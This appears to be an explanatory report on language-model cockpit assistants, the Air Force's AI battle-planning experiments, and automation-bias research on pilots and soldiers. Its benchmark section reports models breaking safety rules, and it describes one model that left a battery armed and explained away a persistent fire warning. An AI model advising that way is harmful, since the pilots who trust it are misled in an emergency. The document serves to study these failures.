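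The simulator tracks some facts that the model cannot change directly, such as whether a fire is still burning. The fire goes out only after the model takes the necessary steps, so the model gets no credit for merely announcing success. The researchers drew 259 safety rules from the handbooks. Some forbid an action outright, such as shutting down the healthy engine. Others forbid an action under certain conditions, such as restoring electrical power during a fire. Others require an action at once, such as setting the glide speed after an engine failure. A run fails once the model breaks a rule, even if the model later corrects the mistake.

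The table gives results for seven of the models. A successful run meets every goal of the procedure and breaks no safety rule.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved in all three runs | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 9.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
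| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 20.1% |

These models acted directly, whereas a decision aid would only advise, so an attentive pilot might have stopped some of the errors. The researchers also gave the models no emergency procedures to read, so the scores reflect what each model had learnt in training and include no retrieval errors. A good search of the handbook would probably raise the scores, but this test doesn't show by how much.

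A success rate doesn't show how often a model breaks safety rules, which matters in a cockpit. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max succeeded about equally often, but Qwen broke safety rules in nearly one run in ten and Gemini in one run in 200. When Gemini failed, it had usually acted safely but not finished the procedure.

The other models also failed mostly by leaving procedures unfinished. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 67% achieved the procedure's critical goals but left some other requirement unmet, and 32% missed a critical goal. Only 20 runs met every goal but broke a safety rule, so software that only blocked forbidden actions would have prevented few of these failures. Small chances of omission add up over a long checklist. If a model gets each of 15 steps right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole checklist in only about 74% of attempts (0.98¹⁵).

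The same model often performed a step in one run and left it out in another. In 31% of the 876 model-task pairs, the three runs included both successes and failures. The simulator always responds the same way to the same actions, so the variation came from the models. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one by a weighted random draw. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely piece. The model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1.

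The researchers used a low temperature of 0.2, which raises the odds of one option over another to the fifth power. Suppose a model choosing a battery setting would otherwise give "off" a probability of 60% and "on" 40%. The odds in favour of "off" rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, but the model still chooses "on" in roughly one run in nine. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will give the same advice next time.

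Failures were more common in some emergencies than in others. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 72.6% success rate, so if every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 38% of them (0.726³) three times out of three. It solved 53%, because it handled some emergencies dependably and others badly. An electrical fire in the Cessna was among the hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 47% of those runs, and nine of the 12 models failed every run.

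In one of these runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery armed, writing that this was probably right "for normal operation". The handbook requires the battery to be off, and leaving it armed kept the fire burning. The fire warning appeared on each of the model's five later checks, but the model's reasoning attributed it to a light that might stay on until someone reset it. The model then opened the cabin vents and switched the main electrical power back on, both of which the handbook forbids until the fire is out. A pilot taking this advice would have had a plausible reason to ignore the fire warning, the only instrument reading that contradicted the advice.

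### When general knowledge overrides the handbook

Some of the wrong steps followed from sensible ideas about flying that did not fit the aircraft. The researchers examined the reasoning of four models in detail. Three of them tried to starve a fire in the Piper's engine by closing the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine housing. The handbook requires that flap to be open. All four left part of the Cessna's avionics on during an electrical fault because pilots need radios and navigation, although the handbook calls for switching that part off.

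As models become more capable, their careless omissions seem to fall faster than their failures with a stated reason. The four models' success rates ranged from 12% to 59%. The weakest had 526 unmet goals or broken rules with no reason stated in its text, and the strongest had 114. Failures with a stated reason varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the four, showed a similar pattern. It succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 tasks from scenarios where the same mistaken reason had appeared in several models' text, and in 80% of runs on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models.

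This strengthens the case for giving an assistant the handbook, but only if the assistant follows the handbook over general knowledge when the two conflict. *AeroCopilotBench* did not test whether assistants do this. Closing off the air to a fire sounds right to most people, so a pilot may share the mistaken idea and have little reason to question the advice.

Knowledge exams don't reveal the problem. Six of the models answered between 74% and 89% of 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions correctly, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12% to 59%. Qwen3.5-397B scored about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the questions, but its success rate in the emergencies was less than half as high.

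### The Air Force's planning experiments

Military planners choose from many more possible answers than a checklist contains. Each answer, called a course of action, is a proposed plan that matches aircraft, weapons, routes and timing to an objective. Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested software that helps produce such plans, in a series of tests called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of Air Force programmers write tools within days or weeks, and air battle managers use them in a simulated battle. The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous, and its accounts do not identify which tools used language models.

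The first experiment, DASH-1, took place in April 2025. Its tools identified possible, permissible and desirable actions when something new appeared in the battle, such as a target or a person in need of rescue. Battle managers first worked without the software and then handled similar scenarios with it. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that teams with the tools decided seven times faster, and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions with an error rate similar to people's. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, since the managers always used the tools second.

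The DASH-2 experiment, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for a target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times faster per plan. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program behind the experiments, claimed only a sixteen-fold speedup in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The published accounts do not explain the difference.

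Some of the plans would not have worked. For example, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the program, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the software had proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Cloud can block the heat these weapons use to find their targets. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the developers had too little time to build in checks.

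The official account was more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as humans. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with participants from the United States, Canada and Britain. The software had to generate fuller plans than before, for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports results that look like a reversal of DASH-2. The best tool's plans were 97% viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for plans made by people. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than one. Ohlund said his team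 observed no hallucinations.

### What the 97% leaves open

The Air Force judged the plans itself, but the published accounts define neither "viable" nor "tactically valid". Ohlund said the software took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. He did not explain whether a plan had to satisfy all of these, or how the judges treated one that needed a small repair. One participant called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such a plan might or might not count as viable, depending on the criteria. It is also unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

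The reliability of the percentages also depends on how many plans were tested. If 32 of 33 plans passed, the score would be 97%, but the tool's true rate could plausibly be as low as 84%. If 970 of 1,000 passed, the plausible range would be about 96% to 98%. The accounts give neither the number of plans nor the scores of the other tools. The tool that scores best of several in a short trial will also tend to have been somewhat lucky, so its score may fall in a second trial.

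Conditions favoured the software in some respects. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, one hour and a good deal of stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted its spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so the software could use them. The comparison is still informative because real battles also bring stress and unfamiliar problems, but they seldom leave time to prepare the data so carefully. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

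A plan without hallucinations can still fail because it leaves out something important. For example, a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon under cloud may involve a real weapon, an aircraft that can carry it and a real target, but it fails because it ignores the weather. DASH-3 was a poor test of whether developers had fixed this fault because the simulation did not fully include weather, although organisers introduced some effects by hand, such as a closed airfield.

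A viable plan may also be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models in simulated military decisions and found a significant risk that they would suggest strikes that break the laws of war. It is unclear from the DASH-3 accounts whether legality counted towards the score. Outside researchers are building their own tests of how well language models plan, including *MA-Bench* (2026), but they cannot rescore the DASH plans without access to the plans and the scoring criteria.

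In a more complicated experiment in May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools in one workflow. The first identified what was in the battle, the second matched forces to it, and the third wrote courses of action. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only 73% of cases. One battle manager said his team could finish five or six assignments in the time one had taken. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes the analysis as unfinished and gives no figure for the viability of the courses of action.

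### Checking plans that look right

Any battle manager would notice and reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission, and would probably distrust the tool's next few proposals too. A plan to use an infrared-guided weapon against a target under cloud is harder to catch because everything the plan states makes sense. To reject it, the battle manager has to think of cloud, which the plan doesn't mention, know how the weapon finds its target, and check the weather over the target area.

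The effect on accepted plans can be large. Write *v* for the share of plans that are viable and *c* for the chance that a reviewer catches a flawed one, and assume that the reviewer never rejects a good plan. The share of accepted plans that are flawed is then

(1 − *v*)(1 − *c*) / (*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *c*)).

If a planner is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are so absurd that reviewers catch 99% of them, about 0.4% of accepted plans are flawed. If an equally accurate planner makes subtle mistakes and reviewers catch half of them, the figure is about 18%. Testers therefore learn little about the risk of using a planner from its accuracy unless they also measure how often people catch its errors.

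Checking is even harder when a tool produces many options. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, about three times as long as people took to write three plans themselves.

In practice nobody would read all of the thousands of options. DefenseScoop describes tools that ranked their options and often gave reasons, so a busy battle manager could look at just the first few. The accuracy of those few matters far more than the average accuracy over thousands, and the Air Force has not published it. Ranking also doesn't correct for factors the software leaves out. For example, if it leaves out cloud, it may rank infrared-guided weapons highest even in cloudy weather.

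Several options do not necessarily provide a fallback, because a single missing factor can make all of them flawed. If three options each have a 30% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, all three will be flawed less than 3% of the time. If the flaws all come from the same missing factor, all three can be flawed up to 30% of the time.

The most useful suggestions may be the hardest to check. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he welcomed software that proposed options he wouldn't have thought of. He would naturally send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, for example, but a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, which would make it hard for him to spot a flaw in a plan that relied on them. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs,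 argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine for narrow uses in which people still have a good sense of what the result should look like. Errors are easier to catch in such uses, but the software would offer fewer of the unfamiliar options that the sergeant valued.

Software could do part of the checking, but a second language model is a doubtful choice. According to *IFPV* (2026), a research system for writing and verifying military plans, language models have difficulty reasoning about the effects of actions, which weakens both their plans and their reviews of plans. The system therefore runs each plan in a simulation against an opponent. *IFPV* reports 19.4% better mission success than with a language model that writes a plan in one step. A simulation can catch an aircraft running out of fuel even if the written plan looks convincing, but only if it models fuel. A simulated battle without clouds,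 like much of DASH-3, would not catch the mistake of recommending the infrared-guided weapon.

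## Why pilots follow wrong advice or miss what the aid missed

A wrong recommendation does no harm if the pilot notices it in time. Since the early 1990s, researchers have planted errors in the advice pilots receive in flight simulators and measured how often the pilots notice. Most of these studies tested electronic checklists, warning messages and route planners that followed fixed rules, so they provide little evidence of how often an AI aid will be wrong, but they are evidence of how people treat advice that is usually right.

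With the planted errors, pilots can make both commission and omission errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both to using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This heuristic, or mental shortcut, works well as long as the aid is right.

### How checking declines

The more accurate an aid is, the less a pilot gains from checking it. Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and always exposes a wrong recommendation. If the aid is right 95% of the time, a pilot who checks every recommendation spends an average of five minutes for each error found. If accuracy falls to 75%, the average falls to one minute, but a pilot who has stopped checking will not find out that checking has become more useful.

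Much of the reason for having an aid is that a pilot who no longer checks the gauges can attend to the radio or the approach instead. Skitka measured the errors this can cause in *Automation*, a report for NASA on experiments with students. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

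The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when its instructions were right 94% of the time, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, but a correlation among 39 people cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

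The aid did not noticeably free attention for the joystick either. Students who had it tracked the target no better than those without it and found the experiment just as hard. Automation bias may not require competing tasks. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review of research, much of it medical, that also found the bias among people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in scans.

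Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who follow an aid without looking at easily available contrary evidence from people who look at it and follow the aid anyway. Designers who put the relevant gauge reading next to the advice could help the first group, but this would do little for people who looked at the reading and discounted it.

To separate the two explanations, Skitka had 70 students read about an airliner emergency. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to turn off, each time with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. A version about a car gave the same overall result.

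Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check. This is reasonable, but the students in the written exercise had exact reliability figures and both readings in front of them. A pilot in a real emergency has no such figures and must also fly the aircraft, so discounting may be more common there than in the exercise.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

Pilots made a similar choice between engines in a NASA simulator. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two types of electronic checklist with a paper one in an emergency that involved shutting down an engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error, so the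 emergency was evidently confusing even without wrong advice.

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that crews with electronic checklists also talked less before they decided. This removed one of the ways crews normally catch mistakes. Mosier and colleagues saw a similar danger when crews carried out the steps from memory, so automation was not the only thing that discouraged crews from gathering information. Either way, a crew can finish a procedure quickly without going back to the engine instruments.

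In their 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials, on simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. They found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been present. A pilot may therefore sincerely report having checked an indication that never appeared, so asking pilots whether they checked is a poor substitute for recording what they looked at.

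*Safety in Avionics* (2000), an Aviation Today trade-press article on this research, reports a higher rate than the 75%. In one test, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message, despite a reminder that five other indicators could help them confirm a fire.

### A route between two thunderstorms

Sometimes pilots cannot detect bad advice by checking any single gauge. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours in commercial aircraft. All of them could draw a route on a map and have the computer calculate its fuel use and arrival time.

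Ten pilots had only this drawing tool. Ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The other ten had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

In one of the four cases, storms lay across the route of a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it automatically suggested an eastern route between two large, severe thunderstorms that might have merged. One of the ten pilots with only the drawing tool chose that route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. With groups this small, a gap as large as the one between one and four would occur about 30% of the time even if the designs made no difference.

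Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions also worked out other kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew or requested a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it. They then fell back on the computer's bad route without considering what would happen if the forecast for the storms beside it was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

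These pilots considered an alternative but judged it more strictly than the tool's suggestion. They did not accept the advice blindly, and telling them to consider an alternative would not have helped. Layton and colleagues therefore thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation and looked at what each tool had led pilots to examine.

For a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, pilots who drew their own route had to choose it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the shortest route turned towards a storm. Six of the ten saw how close it passed and chose a route farther north in case the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions from the computer, 18 took its route, mostly after seeing that it looked acceptable on a map of the whole country. Both choices were reasonable in that case, but pilots who never looked closely at the turn had less reason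 to consider that the forecast might be wrong.

Some pilots who drew routes unaided also chose poor ones. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots with only the drawing tool turned south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later than on a northern route. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the map of winds. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 19 went north. One pilot who drew his own route to San Antonio went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than he needed to.

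The timing of a suggestion may matter as well as its content. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, a related paper on three versions of a flight-planning tool, covers 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots. It reports that a suggestion made early in people's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation and the alternatives. An aid could wait until the pilot has formed a first view, but in an engine fire that delay might do more harm than the bias. Layton and colleagues proposed showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also warned that people might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one.

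### Reporting a problem or commanding a response

An aid can report a problem or tell the pilot how to respond. In a 2001 experiment on aircraft icing, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the icing status and nine had a display that gave commands. The researchers also varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

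Pilots handled the ice better than the unaided group when either display gave accurate information, and worse when the information was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm when it came as commands or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Nine pilots per group is a small sample for comparing displays, although the repeated approaches make each pilot's results more dependable.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a pilot given a status report must still work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the report does not match the aircraft's behaviour. A command lets the pilot skip that step, which saves time when the command is right. Whether a status display is better therefore depends on how often the aid is wrong and how many seconds the pilot has. The result for unfamiliar icing is harder to address through design, because pilots need advice most in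 the conditions where they know least and so are least able to check it.

Many of the newer assistants, including *LeRAAT*, are closer to command displays. Arnold and colleagues' simulator study is direct evidence that wrong AI advice can harm pilots too. Unlike the older displays, language models also write explanations. An explanation may reveal an error, but it can also give a reason to dismiss evidence against the advice, as happened with the persistent fire warning in *AeroCopilotBench*.

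### Experience, a second pilot and instruction

Flying experience does not reliably protect pilots from automation bias. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' performance and how much or what type of flying they had done. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the 1998 cockpit study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Years of working with equipment that rarely fails could have that effect.

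Less experienced radiologists, however, were more likely than experienced ones to follow wrong recommendations when reading mammograms, according to research that Jovchevski and colleagues also describe. The wrong recommendations made diagnoses less accurate at every level of experience. Experience may help people recognise a wrong answer once they examine the evidence, but make them less inclined to look for a problem that the aid has not flagged.

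A second crew member should help if both people check independently. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the task with the joystick, gauges and map. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the students working alone.

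The pairs were students, and the co-pilots had to solve up to 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the display, so trained crews might do better. Professional pilots flying in pairs also showed automation bias in a parallel NASA simulation, but no pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation could not show whether the second pilot reduced errors. At the least, a second person who relies on the same aid is not an independent check.

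The same student experiment tested three kinds of training. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another was told that they must. A third group was also told to check them, and learnt about automation bias, the errors it causes and how to prevent them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

Neither the prompt nor the order to check had a significant effect. Students who learnt about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group that heard only that they could check. They did not make fewer omission errors, possibly because a wrong instruction can remind people of their training, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. Skitka measured the improvement shortly after the training, so it is uncertain whether it would last through months of nearly always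 correct advice.

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it either. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

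These experiments did not involve the danger or exhaustion of combat. Hay writes that nobody yet knows how strongly automation bias will affect Army units under such stress. He wants the Army to vary fatigue and pace in realistic exercises and measure how soldiers' use of AI changes.

### When an aid becomes worse than no aid

A simple model shows when wrong advice outweighs the benefit of right advice. Suppose a pilot has to choose between two options, only one of which is correct. Write *r* for the aid's reliability, *d* for the share of correct advice that the pilot rejects and *w* for the share of wrong advice that the pilot follows. With two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right one, so the pilot's accuracy with the aid is

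*A* = *r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose pilots choose correctly 85% of the time without an aid. With one, they reject 2% of its correct advice and follow 60% of its wrong advice. The 60% is between the rates in Skitka's two simulator experiments, where students followed 65% and 54% of wrong instructions. If the aid is 95% reliable, the pilots' accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 95%. If the aid's reliability gradually declines to 75%, their accuracy falls to 83.5%, slightly below the 85% they achieve alone.

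Correct advice raises the pilots' accuracy from 85% to 98%, a gain of 13 points, but wrong advice lowers it to 40%, a loss of 45 points. To avoid lowering their overall accuracy, the aid therefore has to be right about 78% of the time (45 / (45 + 13)), or about three and a half times as often as it is wrong. An aid that is right 75% of the time would make these pilots less accurate than they are without it.

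The table varies only the assumed share of wrong advice that pilots follow. The 43% is the rate among the students who had learnt about automation bias, and the 75% is the rate with the automated engine checklist.

| Wrong advice followed | Accuracy with a 95% reliable aid | Accuracy with an 85% reliable aid | Accuracy with a 75% reliable aid | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 96.0% | 91.9% | 87.8% | 68% |
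| 60% | 95.1% | 89.3% | 83.5% | 78% |
| 75% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 82% |

When an aid is 95% reliable, the accuracy of pilots who follow 75% of its wrong advice is less than two percentage points below that of pilots who follow 43%. When reliability falls to 75%, the gap is eight points. A trial of an aid that is working well can therefore miss users' tendency to follow wrong advice, which will matter once the aid's accuracy drops. To measure this tendency, testers have to give users wrong advice on purpose.

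Skitka's first experiment gives the model some support. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly and either missed the other 12 or gave a wrong instruction. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events, and students without it to about 84. The aid therefore improved overall accuracy, even though automation bias led to many errors on the 12 events it got wrong.

The 78% figure depends on several simplifications, so it is not a safety standard. The model assumes that pilots working alone would be 85% accurate both on the cases the aid gets right and on those it gets wrong. If the aid fails mostly in haze, where pilots also do badly, its wrong advice lowers their accuracy by less than 45 points. If it fails on cases that pilots find easy, such as a truck painted with stripes, the drop is larger. The model also treats every mistake as equally serious and ignores the time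 an aid saves. With more than two options, a pilot who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong option.

The most important assumption is that pilots rely on the aid just as much when it becomes less reliable. They might not notice the change, because at 75% reliability they make about 165 errors in 1,000 decisions, compared with 150 if they worked alone. If they do become suspicious, the outcome depends on which advice they reject. If they then follow only 40% of wrong advice but also reject 10% of correct advice, they make about 175 errors, more than before they became suspicious. If they follow 40% of wrong advice and still reject only 2% of correct advice, they make about 115. A confidence figure beside each recommendation could help them tell wrong advice from correct advice, provided it stays accurate when conditions change.

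## What wrong markings on a display do to soldiers

A soldier wearing a headset sees a marker whether or not he wants advice, whereas a pilot chooses when to read an assistant's answer. The marker appears in the soldier's view of the terrain, beside the object it refers to, and tends to draw his eye before he has judged the scene. This saves a lot of time when the marker is right. But an aid can leave an enemy unmarked, mark something harmless or put a marker in the wrong place, and each error does a different kind of harm.

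### How a marker guides the eye

A person looking for one target among many similar objects has to check them more or less one at a time. On average the search ends about halfway through, so psychologists often estimate its length as

search time = *a* + *nT*/2,

where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time needed to reject each one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A correct marker leaves only one object to check, so the time falls to *a* + *T*.

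*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 56 psychology students wearing a see-through headset. The students studied a picture of an object for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 similar objects made of toy blocks. The researchers estimated that rejecting an object took about 0.4 seconds, so by the formula a perfect marker should save about nine seconds. An arrow in the headset that kept pointing at the target saved about ten. When the arrow was right, students chose the correct object 89% of the time, compared with 65% without an aid.

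For half of the students, the aid was wrong in two of every 12 trials. In those trials, the target was absent and the aid pointed to a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The students knew that the aid could be wrong, but with the arrow they correctly reported that the target was absent only 13% of the time. They also took longer than when the arrow was right, so some probably had doubts and chose the lookalike anyway. This is automation bias again, and it was strongest with the arrow, the aid that helped most when it was right.

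Another aid kept a picture of the target on the display but did not show where the target was. Students took about 15 seconds longer with it than with the arrow, and also longer than with no aid. Their accuracy was 80% when the target was in the room. When it was absent, the paper gives their accuracy as 43% in one place and 57% in another, but either figure is far better than 13%. These students could compare the picture with the object in front of them, while those with the arrow had to rely on memory.

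The arrow still helped on average. At 83% reliability, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 76%, compared with 65% unaided. If students kept responding to right and wrong arrows as they did here, they would do better without the arrow only if it were right less than about 68% of the time. The picture gives about 74% even on the lower figure, so the arrow's main advantage at this reliability is speed. That may be reason enough for a soldier under fire to use the arrow, but an observer with a minute to spare has less reason to prefer it.

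Markers can also make people less likely to notice things the aid has not marked, an effect called attentional tunnelling. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) asked 16 military personnel to find camouflaged targets while also matching the ground to a map, a task called terrain association. Warden and colleagues describe a 2001 article by the same two researchers, in which the markers were right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped soldiers more than a hand-held display did when it was right, but hindered them more when it pointed at something harmless. Soldiers with headset markers also became worse at detecting more important threats that were unmarked.

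Pilots have a similar problem with head-up displays, which project symbols onto the view ahead. According to a meta-analysis that Warden and colleagues cite, symbols aligned with the outside world were especially helpful, but they made pilots worse at detecting events the display did not show.

A later Army experiment found no clear tunnelling. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) had 40 soldiers guard a checkpoint in virtual reality. As a figure in camouflage walked towards them, the soldiers had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In one block of trials the display drew a yellow box around the approaching figure, in another it gave him a soft yellow glow, and in a third it added nothing. To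 imitate a real aid's mistakes, the display also highlighted about a third of the civilians walking around.

The soldiers reported about 88% of the civilians in the windows, with no clear difference between the displays. But a civilian appeared in 80% of trials, always in one of four windows, and kept moving. An unmarked gunman in combat would be much less predictable, so the result is weak evidence against tunnelling.

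The glow did worse than the box in some respects, although designers had hoped it would distract people less. With the glow, soldiers detected 81% of civilians who appeared while they were looking at the approaching figure, compared with 90% when the timing did not depend on where they were looking. Soldiers also found the glow more frustrating than no marker, and several said it hurt their eyes. The researchers suspect that its grainy rendering flickered, so a smoother glow might do better.

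### False markers and missing markers

Developers can make an aid miss fewer targets by letting it raise more false alarms. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested which error does more harm by asking 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. Each participant used six aids in turn, with reliability from 25% to 100%. The aids left some tanks unmarked for one group and put tank icons above some houses for the other.

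Missing icons did little harm. Participants searched for longer, found the unmarked tanks themselves and never did worse than without an aid. False icons did much more harm. Even when only a fairly small share of the icons were false, participants missed more tanks than without an aid, although every tank in those pictures had an icon. Overall, participants shown false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank.

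As the aid got worse, these participants accepted more of its false icons instead of ignoring it, and they spent less time on each picture. The researchers think the clutter overwhelmed them and they stopped trying. Distant tanks made the problem worse, because participants had more trouble checking the icons for themselves.

The comparison between the groups is not quite even. Each aid had 36 "targets", but the researchers counted the falsely marked houses among them. At 25% reliability, one group had 36 tanks to find, nine of them with icons. The other group had only nine tanks, all with icons, and 27 marked houses. People tend to overlook rare things, so the second group may have missed some tanks because there were so few.

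The experiment also does not show that missing markers are harmless in the field. The participants were already looking for tanks, and they had trained with an aid that left most tanks unmarked. Soldiers are less likely to notice an unmarked threat if they have learnt that the aid nearly always finds the enemy, or if they are looking at a marked truck when a gunman appears elsewhere.

The two groups gave their aids similar trust ratings, so participants seem not to have noticed how much false icons were harming them. This matters because some sensors under development will let soldiers adjust how readily the software marks an object. An unmarked enemy can kill a soldier, while a false marker seems only annoying, so many soldiers would choose a setting that marks too many objects. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting the setting, training soldiers, or both.

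### Poorer discrimination or greater readiness to say "hostile"

Suppose a unit receives new headsets and its soldiers begin to mistake more friends for enemies. The markers may have made friends and enemies harder to tell apart, or the soldiers may have become readier to call anyone hostile. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two measures. Write *H* for the share of enemies that soldiers call hostile and *F* for the share of friends that they call hostile. Sensitivity, *d*′, and the response criterion, *c*, are then

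*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d*′ means soldiers are better at telling friends from enemies, and a *d*′ of zero means they cannot tell them apart at all. A negative *c* means they lean towards "hostile", and a positive *c* means they lean towards "friend". The table shows invented results for one unit before and after it receives markers.

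| Situation | Enemies called hostile | Friends called hostile | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the markers | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if soldiers are readier to say "hostile" | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Afterwards, if soldiers discriminate less well | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

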